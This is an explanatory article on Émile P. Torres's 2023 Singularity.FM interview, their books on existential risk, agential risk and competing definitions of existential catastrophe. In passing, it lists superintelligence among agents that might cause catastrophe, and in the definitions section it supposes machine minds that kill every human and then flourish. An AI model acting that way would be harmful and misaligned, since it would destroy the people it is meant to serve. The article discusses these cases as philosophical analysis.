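# Émile P. Torres (formerly Phil Torres) on Singularity.FM: existential risk and apocalyptic thinking

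## The interview, the guest and the two books

Singularity.FM is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence, the future of technology and the ethics of both. Nikola Danaylov, founder of the website Singularity Weblog, has published it since 2010, at first as Singularity 1 on 1. Émile P. Torres, an American philosopher and intellectual historian who studies human extinction and how people have imagined it, came on the show in May 2023. Torres uses "they", and published as Phil Torres until the early 2020s. Under that name they wrote two books about the end of the world, *The End* (2016) and *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017). By the time of the interview, they had turned against several of the ideas they held when they wrote the books.

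Torres defined eschatology as "the study of the end of the world" when speaking to Gilliland and Ivanova in *Existential Risks to Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Future Thinkers. The word can also mean any body of belief about that end, as in "Christian eschatology". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

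### The podcast and its host

The "singularity" of the title is a hypothetical moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours and technical change becomes too fast for people to follow. Guests have included Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the idea famous, and Noam Chomsky, whose episode is titled "The Singularity is Science Fiction!" Danaylov had interviewed 170 experts on the subject by June 2015, according to *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (Danaylov, 2015).

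Danaylov goes by "Socrates" on the show. In *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1*, where another interviewer questioned him, Danaylov (2016) joked that asking the questions had always let him hide. The name also reflects his method. In *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, his notes to the Torres interview, Danaylov (2023) describes himself as "a bit of a gadfly" to his listeners' intellectual growth and, he hopes, a midwife to their best ideas. Both images come from Plato, whose Socrates stings a sluggish city awake and helps other people give birth to ideas. Danaylov adds that he has never hidden his own views and doesn't want followers for them.

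Danaylov's introductions to other guests give some idea of how he works. He had written a manifesto for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, but in May 2016 he interviewed Richard Jones, who wrote *Against Transhumanism*. He told listeners that people tend to ignore books they strongly disagree with, and that engaging with such books often makes them rethink. A few months later he introduced Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* as "the best worst book" he had read in a long time, because Hanson wrote so well and had such horrendous things to say. Both introductions appear, with dates, in Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM*, a copy of the show's feed.

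In "Technology is NOT Enough!", a short monologue from October 2016 on the same feed, Danaylov complains that the belief that science will save the world is almost the same as "Jesus will save you!", a passive and half-religious hope. Torres had made a similar comparison that year in the Religion Dispatches interview *Aliens, Nanobots, & Microbes*. Torres said that Kurzweil's account of cosmic history resembles some Christian ideas, with everlasting life for believers and a warning that anyone who declines the technology will get left behind.

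Host and guest had also changed their views in roughly the same direction. Torres spent about a decade as a transhumanist before becoming a critic. In a February 2026 episode note, also carried by Play Podcasts, Danaylov describes his old manifesto as confident and certain, and says he later returned to doubt. All this suggests that Torres could expect the 2023 interview to be more friendly than adversarial.

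### When the interview took place

Torres appears once on the episode list of Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*, in Episode 309 of 3 May 2023. The interview is often placed in 2016 or 2017, when the two books were new, but Torres is not among the guests in Episodes 184 to 233, which run from January 2016 to April 2019, or in the next fifty episodes. Danaylov's notes to Episode 309 mention no earlier visit. Nobody can rule out a deleted episode, though no trace of one has surfaced. The list numbers the May 2026 interview with Peter Leyden as Episode 332, while a second feed that ends with the same interview holds 335 items. The extra three could just as well be duplicates or trailers.

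The episode dates are a further reason to doubt that there was an interview about the second book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, which came out in October 2017. The dated feed has nothing between 21 June 2017, when Danaylov released a conversation with the science educator Bill Nye, and 16 March 2018.

Torres gave many interviews on other shows in those two years, and one of them may explain the early date. On the day *The End* came out, they pointed readers to a conversation with Thomas Smith on the podcast Atheistically Speaking. In October 2016 they talked with Josh Zepps on Point of Inquiry, which IEET announced in *Doomsday Dread* (2016). They discussed the book with the science communicator Cara Santa Maria in *Secular Apocalypse w/ Phil Torres*, and in 2017 they recorded *XRiskology* for the podcast Physical Attraction. These conversations and the printed interviews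 are better evidence of what Torres thought at the time of the books than anything said in 2023.

### What Episode 309 covers

Danaylov published the conversation as audio and video. It lasts two hours, while most of his episodes last between 46 and 90 minutes, according to Play Podcasts. His notes list the topics but not who argued what.

Eschatology comes first, paired with teleology, the idea that history or nature moves toward a built-in goal. Determinism and inevitability follow. The topics are related because a person who thinks history has a destination will easily see a new technology as bound to arrive, whatever anyone decides. Torres had leaned toward this view in 2016, when they told Religion Dispatches that technology is "an enterprise that's not going to be stopped".

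The notes then list Kurzweil's timeline for the singularity and the ultimate end of the universe. Torres once worked as Kurzweil's research assistant. Torres and the host also discussed ChatGPT, which was five months old, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do the whole range of human intellectual work. The next topics in the notes are Torres's Baptist upbringing, the Rapture (the sudden removal of believers from the earth to meet Christ), and the need to watch for one's own biases and blind spots.

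Danaylov also lists transhumanism as a topic, together with religion and eugenics, the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. Another topic is the difficulty of defining and measuring intelligence. This matters for transhumanism because anyone who proposes to make people more intelligent needs an account of what intelligence is and a way of ranking people by it. Torres has argued elsewhere that transhumanism and related ideas descend from eugenics.

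The remaining subjects are the nature of existential risks and the dangers of what Danaylov calls "(Radical) Longtermism". Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority, or the leading one. In the notes, Danaylov calls the mathematics of *Astronomical Waste* dubious. In that paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates how many possible lives humanity forfeits by delaying the settlement of space.

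The balance of topics distinguishes the 2023 interview from those of 2016. Interviewers in 2016 asked Torres about pathogens, nanobots and the Islamic State, while much of the 2023 conversation was about the beliefs of people who write about catastrophe professionally.

### Torres before and after 2017

Torres was born in 1982 and grew up in Maryland in a fundamentalist evangelical family, hearing talk of the Rapture. In *The End*, a March 2016 interview with INDY Week, they said they vividly remembered fearing that Bill Clinton was the Antichrist. They told Religion Dispatches that they must have been in elementary school when Clinton was elected, and that they thought they had suffered a bit psychologically from taking such things seriously. They later left the religion and became an atheist, but remained interested in end times.

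Torres studied philosophy at the University of Maryland and took a master's degree in neuroscience at Brandeis University in 2009, while also spending a year as a special student in Harvard's philosophy department. For a while they worked as a musician and audio engineer. Torres told INDY Week that they returned to the subject of the apocalypse as a scholar because of a new field that began to appear at universities, notably Oxford and Cambridge, around 2001. Its researchers' warnings sounded somewhat like the ones Torres had heard as a child, but the researchers argued from science and evidence.

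Torres worked at the edge of that field, without a university post. Mountain Beltway's *The End, by Phil Torres* (2019), written by a geology teacher who invited Torres to speak to a class, calls them an independent scholar. They were an affiliate scholar of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with transhumanist roots. They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technology and existential risk, and founded the small X-Risks Institute. Truthout's *Phil Torres*, an author note from the time of the first book, lists both connections. By the 2017 Physical Attraction episode, Torres was a "former contributor" to the Future of Life Institute.

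Torres also worked as a journalist. Vice's author page, *Phil Torres*, lists articles from 2017 on nuclear disarmament, on what today's children might live to see, and on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways to do good. One is an interview with the physicist Max Tegmark about artificial intelligence. Several of these people and ideas also appeared on Danaylov's show around the same time, which may be another reason an early Torres episode sounds so plausible.

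Torres's name changed between the end of 2020 and the summer of 2022. Philosophy Now's *Phil Torres*, in the December 2020/January 2021 issue, still uses the old name for an essay that imagines using biotechnology to solve intractable philosophical problems, a thoroughly transhumanist idea. The podcast Dave Troy Presents released *Against Longtermism with Émile Torres* (2022) on 25 August 2022, and by then its host could introduce the guest as a leading critic of longtermism. Both earlier books remain under Phil Torres in catalogues and reviews.

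Torres received a doctorate from Leibniz Universität Hannover in 2023 and published the research as *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*. According to Data & Society's *Émile P. Torres*, that year they and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of ideologies including transhumanism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru argue that these ideologies helped launch and speed up Silicon Valley's race to build AGI. Torres was still writing on these themes in July 2026, when The Nation's *Émile Torres* listed an essay about the push to "merge" people with AI.

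### *The End* (2016)

Pitchstone Publishing, an atheist press, published *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* on 16 February 2016, with a foreword by the philosopher Russell Blackford. Written for general readers, the book is half about secular risks and half about religious views of the end. In a blog post published the same day, Debunking Christianity's *The End was near, and now it's here!* (2016), Torres wrote that their "number one goal" was to get the new atheists, writers who attacked religious faith in the 2000s as false and harmful, and scholars in the small field of existential risk studies to talk to each other. Torres thought each group knew something the other didn't. The risk scholars knew about dual-use technology, which can be used to help or to harm, and the atheists knew about believers who might welcome the world's destruction.

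Descriptions of the book differ in emphasis. IEET's announcement, *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016), emphasizes the survey of hazards, from nuclear weapons to superintelligence, and treats the religious material as the missing half of the picture. Foreword Reviews' *The End* describes religion as running throughout the book, with a particular focus on Muslim extremism, and predicts controversy among religious groups. The interviewer for Religion Dispatches counted seventeen endorsements, sixteen of them by men, and asked whether the ideas would seem to come from a "clubby fringe". Torres acknowledged the imbalance and attributed it partly to the new atheist movement, which they called extremely masculine and perhaps even sexist to some extent.

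### *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017)

The second book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks*, came from the same publisher in October 2017. Torres wrote it as a textbook. The foreword is by Martin Rees, the cosmologist and Astronomer Royal, who appeared on Singularity.FM in March 2019. According to its library description, the book surveys risks from asteroid impacts and climate change to molecular nanotechnology and machine superintelligence, then analyzes strategies for reducing them. The description also includes the moral thesis that avoiding an existential catastrophe should be among our highest priorities. The first book's theme was the danger of faith, while the second focuses more on ethics and what humanity would lose.

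The same description calls the book the first scholarly survey of its subject, and the IEET had similarly presented *The End* as the first popular book to explore all the most pressing risks. These are sales claims and warrant some caution. In a post on publication day, Torres credits the philosopher John Leslie with founding the field twenty years earlier and names Richard Posner, Rees and Bostrom among those who expanded it.

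A better case for the book's originality rests on its treatment of agential risk, the part of a risk that comes from people or groups who would cause a catastrophe, by intent or by error, if they had the means. Steven Umbrello, in a 2018 *Book Review* for the journal *Futures*, praised the volume as a well-researched introduction and called the inclusion of agential risk, Torres's specialism, welcome and novel. Umbrello's disclaimer mentions the IEET, Torres's own institute, so he may not be a complete outsider. But the topic he singled out does connect the two books. In 2016 Torres had complained to Gilliland and Ivanova that almost nobody in the field had said anything about the agents, and asked, "Who would want to destroy the world?"

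## Religious belief about the end of the world, and who might bring it about

In *The End*, Torres's answer to that question is largely about religion. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Religions and sciences both describe ways the world could end.
2. The religious accounts rest on revelation and the scientific ones on evidence.
3. What people believe about the end of the world affects what they do.
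4. Dual-use technology is making it possible for small groups, and perhaps single people, to do damage that once took a state.
5. So a belief about a supernatural end can make a real catastrophe more likely.

### Prophecy and evidence

Torres told Gilliland and Ivanova that the first story of the end times came from the ancient Persian prophet Zoroaster. It included a final battle, a resurrection of the dead and a last judgment, and Torres said Christianity and Islam borrowed quite a bit from it. In INDY Week, Torres placed Zoroaster two millennia before Christ, which is earlier than most historians do; common estimates run from about 1500 to 500 BCE. Historians also disagree about how much the later religions borrowed, partly because the fullest Zoroastrian accounts of the end survive only in medieval texts. The argument requires only that such stories be old and widespread, which they are.

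Torres used the difference in evidence to separate being alarmed from being an alarmist. Suppose two people are on a street corner, both waving their arms and shouting that the end is near. If one has read the climate research and the other is relying on a prophecy, both are alarmed, but only the second is an alarmist. Secular people can be alarmists too. Torres's examples included a survivalist who expects an earthquake in the American heartland to bring down society. The distinction is useful because it depends on the evidence for a warning rather than its tone. It helps less when the evidence is thin, as it is for several hazards in *The End*, such as hostile aliens.

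Torres relied mostly on dispensationalism, a Protestant reading of biblical prophecy, to show how belief can lead to action. Dispensationalists believe that after the Rapture there will be seven years of war and disaster under the Antichrist, and that Jesus will then return to rule for a thousand years. The prophecy requires a Jewish state, so Torres argued that it gives believers a reason to defend Israel whatever the consequences. Belief can also lead people to ignore a danger. Torres cited John Shimkus, a Republican congressman who said that God's promise to Noah was a reason not to worry about global warming.

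These examples show that prophecy comes up in political talk, but not how much it changes policy, because politicians have other reasons to support Israel or oppose climate laws. Torres also suggested that prophecy influenced Arthur Balfour, whose 1917 declaration backed a Jewish homeland in Palestine, but wasn't sure whether Balfour held dispensationalist beliefs or had only grown up around them.

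The claim about technology is easier to defend. Nuclear weapons need materials that are rare and dangerous to handle, which has kept them in the hands of states. Torres expected biotechnology, and later perhaps nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, to lack this barrier. If so, beliefs that were harmless when their holders had no power could become dangerous. In its description of the book, IEET complains that much of humanity already believes in an apocalypse but is "preoccupied with the wrong apocalyptic scenarios".

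### Tools and the people who use them

Ten days after the book came out, Torres (2016) proposed a branch of research on the people who might cause a catastrophe, in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*. With one or two possible exceptions, a technology can't cause a catastrophe by itself, so the risk requires both a tool and an agent who uses it. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everyone has access to many weapons that could end civilization, but everyone is peaceful. In the other, only one such weapon exists, but a quarter of the population has access to it, and they are all psychopaths. Most of us would rather live in the peaceful world, so counting weapons isn't enough to measure the danger.

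Peaceful people can still cause a catastrophe by accident, which Torres calls "error" to distinguish it from "terror", or causing one on purpose. In *Agential Risks*, a journal paper from August 2016, Torres writes that far more people seem able to cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so deliberately. Torres also writes there that greater intelligence doesn't protect much against error, since humans have created more dangers than any other animal. Four months later, Torres cited studies linking intelligence to fewer accidents and suggested cognitive enhancement as a remedy. These claims could both be true, because the first compares species and the second compares people, but Torres doesn't reconcile them.

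Someone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everyone else dead and be willing to die too. This rules out most terrorists and states, because their goals require their own side to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have achieved a united Ireland by causing human extinction. Seeking a permanent collapse of civilization requires a less extreme motive, because someone could want that without wishing to kill anybody.

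*Agential Risks* lists five kinds of agent. The first is a superintelligence, which counts as an agent because it would choose its own actions. The second is people with private grievances, modeled on the school shooter who wants to kill as many people as possible before dying. Torres thinks this may be the largest group. Radical environmentalists might decide that other species would be better off without us, though Torres notes that the vast majority of environmental movements have been peaceful. Religious terrorists might believe that God wants the world destroyed so that it can be saved. Rogue states are unlikely to seek extinction, but one that conquered the world could impose a permanent tyranny. In December Torres added negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimize suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart had pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to favor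 painlessly ending all life.

Only one of these six kinds is religious, which is a problem for the argument of *The End*. In the publication-day post on Debunking Christianity, Torres argued that faith is dangerous because it is wrong. That could be true of someone who expects paradise after Armageddon. But a negative utilitarian may have every fact right and differ from other people only about what matters. Correcting false beliefs about the supernatural would not make that person any less dangerous, and it probably would not help with most of the people with grievances either.

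Torres kept revising the list of agents. Two papers from 2018 tried to catalogue every kind, and *Who shapes global risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls them major early works on the subject. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts agents by whether they aim to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. This is an improvement because people with the same motive can have very different aims. The chapter also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would bear most responsibility if a global catastrophe had already happened. Torres now wants research on both questions.

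### What happens when many people have the means

Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each then has a 99.9% chance of not causing one. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If *n* people each have a chance *p* of doing something, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres gave a similar example about accidents. If 500 people out of 10 billion could end civilization by mistake, and each had a 1% chance per decade of doing so, the chance of a collapse within the decade would be 99%, or about 40% a year.

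The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| People with the means | Yearly chance for each | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 69 years |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 690 years |

When *n* times *p* is small, the yearly risk is close to that product, so dividing either number by ten divides the risk by about ten. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same formula to estimate how long civilizations last, and finds a median survival time of about 0.7 divided by the product of *n* and *p*.

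Nobody knows how many people could cause such a catastrophe, or how likely each would be to do it. Sotos estimated how many might one day have the means by counting scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques, and got about 180,000. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he assumes each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and gets a median survival time of 3.8 years. If a catastrophe also requires large amounts of money, so that only 2,755 organizations or people could cause one, the same assumed chance gives 251 years. Publishing papers is a poor measure of the ability to end civilization, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people were engineering organisms.

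Independence is just as doubtful, because all the people in the calculation depend on the same state of technology. If there is a 90% chance that the technology can't enable any of the 1,000 to cause a catastrophe, the 63% falls to about 6%. They may also need each other. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) argue in *Existential Terrorism* that a catastrophe would be much harder for one person to cause than for a group, and a group usually needs members who share the motive. If the 1,000 formed a single organization that acted only on its leader's order, they would count as one agent, with a yearly risk of 0.1%.

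Other errors make the calculation too optimistic. A failed attempt could inspire imitators, making later attempts more likely. It could also lead governments to tighten security, and Sotos's model leaves out both effects. An average can also hide one very dangerous person. Sotos points out that, in the model, a single agent who acquired the means in order to use them makes the catastrophe certain, however harmless the rest are.

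The calculation shows that if the means ever became widespread, it wouldn't be enough that nearly everyone could be trusted with them. That is a strong reason, unrelated to religion, to limit access to the most dangerous technology. The 63% itself isn't a forecast.

### How many people want the world to end?

Many people believe the end of the world is coming. *Agential Risks* cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. A 2012 Pew report found that 83% of Muslims in Afghanistan and 72% in Iraq expected the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, to come in their lifetime. Torres cites these figures as a warning, but they can also be reassuring. If the American poll was accurate, more than 90 million adults expected the Second Coming within 40 years, and hardly any had tried to hasten it through violence.

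In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2016), an article for Skeptic magazine, Torres concedes that most such believers pose no immediate danger, apart from ignoring problems like global warming. Torres worries about the minority whom the historian Richard Landes calls "active cataclysmic", people who think they have a part to play in bringing about the end. Kallenborn and Ackerman make the same distinction between activists and believers who are content to prepare and wait.

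Even among activists, few seem to want everyone dead. Torres admits in *Agential Risks* that no notable group has combined mass suicide with the aim of killing everyone else. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997 did not attack anyone else. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to start an apocalyptic war but expected its own members to survive. It had spent years seeking weapons of mass destruction, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such groups have vastly exceeded their abilities, and that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. Feltes (2021) reports that analysts also consider terrorist use of highly destructive weapons unlikely, because the weapons are so hard to acquire.

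A fair objection is that people rarely attempt what they know to be impossible, so the lack of past attempts is weak evidence about a future in which the means are easy to get. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves say that advances in biotechnology are reducing the skill required, and that experts disagree about how far this will go. But people can want something, and write about it, without having the means. Manifestos calling for human extinction exist, but they're rare, and most of their authors never act on them.

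In Debunking Christianity's *The Islamic State is a Preview of Apocalyptic Terrorism this Century* (2016), Torres predicted that more people would be able to destroy the world and that more might wish to. One reason was demographic. Pew projected that nonbelievers would be a smaller share of humanity by 2050, and if the proportion of extremists among believers stayed the same, their number would rise. Another reason was climate change, for which Torres cited a study linking a drought in Syria to the civil war in which the Islamic State grew strong. Torres gives no reason to expect the proportion of extremists to stay the same, and concedes that there would also be more people to oppose them.

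Torres also expected another surge of apocalyptic feeling around 2076, which is roughly the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar, and said that scholars who study only technology would miss it. Torres based this on 1979, when the Islamic year 1400 began. That year, militants who said the Mahdi was among them seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca, and the Iranian Revolution took place. This is a good argument for studying religion, but two events around a single turn of the century are weak support for a forecast, and the revolution had many causes besides the calendar.

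Even with an accurate list of dangerous types, the police wouldn't know whom to watch. In May 2019 the philosopher John Danaher interviewed Torres for *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*. They discussed whether people who want to kill everyone exist, then the case for mass surveillance and its problem of false positives. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are dangerous. A test that is right 99% of the time would identify 990 of them, but it would also flag about 80 million harmless people. Torres (2019) adds in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that the spread of destructive technology weakens the states that would carry out the surveillance.

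### Is the study of existential risk an eschatology too?

Torres's upbringing makes it natural to ask whether the field they joined is itself a kind of eschatology. Existential risk scholars and preachers both warn of a break in history that may come soon, and both think the few who see it coming have a special duty. Torres brought this up unprompted with Religion Dispatches, listing Christianity, Marxism, Nazism and Kurzweil's singularity as examples of end-times thinking and remarking that humans have "a tendency to wish for the world to end". In *Apocalypse, Constantly*, Kirsch (2025) finds that fears of extinction, from nuclear war to climate disaster, recur in literature and popular culture.

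Torres again answered that the new warnings rest on evidence. The interviewer objected that we can observe evolution but we don't see any aliens. Torres replied that we don't see quarks either. This isn't a good comparison, because physicists believe in quarks after experiments confirmed the theory's predictions, and nobody had tested a theory of alien attack or runaway nanobots in that way.

A better reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it's true, and that scientific warnings can be withdrawn. Astronomers have now found most of the asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and none of those is on course to hit the earth this century, so there is good reason to worry less about them. Prophecies usually can't be tested this way, and when the predicted day passes, believers often choose a new date. Scholars of existential risk also want to prevent the catastrophe,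 while some believers look forward to it.

This reply works well for asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, but less well for risks where there is little to observe. If people in every age have tended to think the end is near, finding such a story convincing is weak evidence that it is true, so the more speculative risks need better support than a plausible scenario.

The objection is most convincing when it comes to salvation. Torres told Gilliland and Ivanova that humans might be too irrational to trust with the coming technologies, and that perhaps "to survive we need to go extinct". Torres meant that wiser and more moral posthumans would replace us, through changes that people chose freely, and admitted that the plan could backfire badly. Still, the idea that a purified humanity replaces a sinful one and the danger passes is close to the story Torres had heard as a child. Beard and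 Torres (2024), in their history of the field, trace its first phase to an explicitly transhumanist and "techno-utopian" worldview.

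## What counts as an existential risk, and why it would matter

In 2016, Torres said that humans might need to go extinct in order to survive. This makes sense under the field's standard definition of an existential risk, which comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) and covers any risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Posthumans descended from us would still be intelligent life from Earth, so if they lived well, our species could disappear without an existential catastrophe.

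By 2013 Bostrom had reworded the definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) quotes the new version, in which an existential risk threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction ...". The definition specifies "premature" extinction because the universe will eventually become unable to support life. Applying it also requires deciding what sort of future would be good, since it refers to "desirable" development.

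### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

The 2002 definition comes out of a grid that sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each would suffer). The examples are Bostrom's:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | A genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An existential risk |

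People can survive a "terminal" outcome. Bostrom's example for one person is a life sentence in prison, and humanity could likewise survive a global terminal disaster. The larger 2013 grid extends the scale of scope to "pan-generational", which covers all or almost all future generations, and its top level of severity is "crushing". An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) suspected that Bostrom had started adding boxes because of ageing, which is global and terminal because it kills everyone, but doesn't end humanity.

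Bostrom also divided existential catastrophes by outcome. In 2002 he called the classes bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The classes of 2013 correspond to them roughly, in the same order:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
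- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then permanently ruins them.

Technological maturity means having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. If people decided to stop well short of it and lived contentedly for a million years, that would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe. Much of Torres's later criticism starts from this point.

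### Sorting risks by cause

In 2015 Torres mostly wanted to fix Bostrom's grid. It had no box for an inherited mutation, which affects one person now and many descendants later. Torres therefore divided scope into the number of people a disaster affects at one time and the number it affects over time, and used "terminal" only for disasters that leave nobody alive. Under this scheme, a permanent world tyranny is global and endless but survivable. Torres had at first wanted to reserve "existential risk" for extinction, but dropped the idea because nobody could recover or learn from an endless tyranny either.

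*Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* puts more weight on causes. Umbrello's review highlights the "agent-tool coupling", Torres's name for the pairing of a dangerous technology with someone who uses it. Unlike Bostrom's classes, which list outcomes, the coupling shows where to intervene, since a government can restrict the tool or try to change the agent.

Categories based on cause overlap, though. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, has sections on nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. An engineered virus that escapes from a weapons laboratory belongs in two of them and is also an agent-tool coupling. A superintelligence could be both the tool and the agent. Adding up the probabilities for each category would therefore count some disasters twice. According to Beard and Torres, the approach also works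 only when a fairly small number of simple causal chains lead to disaster. And because one cause can have different outcomes, as when a nuclear war ends in extinction, a collapse or a slow recovery, sorting risks by both cause and outcome is more useful than sorting by either alone.

Umbrello's one specific complaint was about the word "posthuman". Transhumanists use it to mean an enhanced successor to humans, while posthumanist scholars use it as part of a critique of humanism. He granted that Torres used the word only in the transhumanist sense. The ambiguity still matters because in 2002 Bostrom defined three of his four classes of existential risk by whether humanity becomes posthuman and what happens afterward.

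### Collapse, tyranny and a chosen extinction

Scholars don't use the term "existential risk" consistently. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse, but uses the term interchangeably with extinction risk for its own purposes. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. She suggests that "large" might mean 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

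The definitions disagree about quite ordinary-sounding cases:

| Case | Extinction | Lost potential | Lost expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collapse leaves a few thousand survivors | No | Only if their descendants never recover | Only if recovery is unlikely |
| A stable tyranny rules the world | No | Yes, if it is permanent | Yes, if it will probably last |
| Everyone chooses a painless extinction | Yes | Yes, if life was worth continuing | Yes, if the future would have been good |
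| A wiser species gradually evolves from us | Yes | No | No |
| Machine minds kill us and flourish | Yes | No | No |

Suppose civilization collapses and almost everyone dies. The survivors might find the easy coal and oil gone, as Bostrom points out, but they might also find libraries. If they have a 95% chance of rebuilding a civilization as good as the old one, and the future is worth nothing if they fail, the collapse reduces the future's expected value by 5%, which is nowhere near an existential catastrophe. If the chance of rebuilding were 5%, the same number of deaths would be an existential catastrophe. The label therefore doesn't measure how terrible the event is for the people in it.

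The requirement of permanence is also awkward, because it excludes damage that ends too late to help the people living through it. Torres (2015) noted in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that if civilization lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not be permanent.

Bostrom places a repressive world government among the "crunches" if it stops humanity from becoming posthuman, and among the "shrieks" if it already has posthuman technology and wastes it. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable in his sense, since humanity could recover. Greaves imagines a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. If "potential" means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it. Expected value gives the more sensible answer, because nearly all the probability has moved to bad futures. Greaves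 concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

Neither version depends on cruelty. Bostrom's example of a permanent limit on progress is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most people are happy. In January 2015, years before turning against longtermism, Torres pointed out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that people can disagree about what counts as progress. A transhumanist measures it by things like growth and information processing, while an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would reach its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Torres saw no fact that could settle the dispute.

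Bostrom considered voluntary extinction in 2002, when he mentioned the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that people will stop having children. He thought this outcome very unlikely, and said it would not be a disaster if it really were better not to exist. His definition therefore assumes that life is generally worth having. Under that definition, extinction that everyone freely but mistakenly chose would still be an existential catastrophe.

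In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state afterward. A painless and unanimous extinction removes most of what is bad about the process, because nobody dies violently or has to watch a child starve. The remaining question is whether an empty world is bad in itself. People who think it isn't would see nothing to regret in the chosen extinction, but could still find the tyranny appalling.

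The last two rows of the table are Torres's examples from 2015. In one, natural selection slowly turns us into a species that is more intelligent, more altruistic and better at controlling dangerous technology. *Homo sapiens* goes extinct, but hardly anyone would call that a catastrophe. In the other, engineers copy the brain of a religious extremist into a computer. The copy multiplies and improves itself, and its descendants kill every human before settling the cosmos and living happily. Despite human extinction, this outcome would be a great success for intelligent life from Earth by the standards of growth and progress.

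Torres proposed solving this by defining the victims as our current population or any future population we care about. This gives the intuitive answer in both examples, but people care about different populations. A transhumanist who welcomed the machine minds as heirs and a parent who didn't would disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened. This disagreement may be unavoidable however the definition is worded, because it is about values.

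### The argument from possible lives

None of this explains why lost potential should matter more than, say, a war that kills a billion people. The best-known argument that it does is from Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. It runs like this:

1. The future could hold vastly more people than are alive today.
2. A good life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and it is better for a good life to exist than not to.
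3. An existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those lives.
4. We should do whatever has the best expected result.
5. So a very small cut in existential risk can outweigh almost any good we could do in the present.

Bostrom supports the first step with an estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He takes it to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. He also gives a far larger figure, for simulated minds. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so:

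10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

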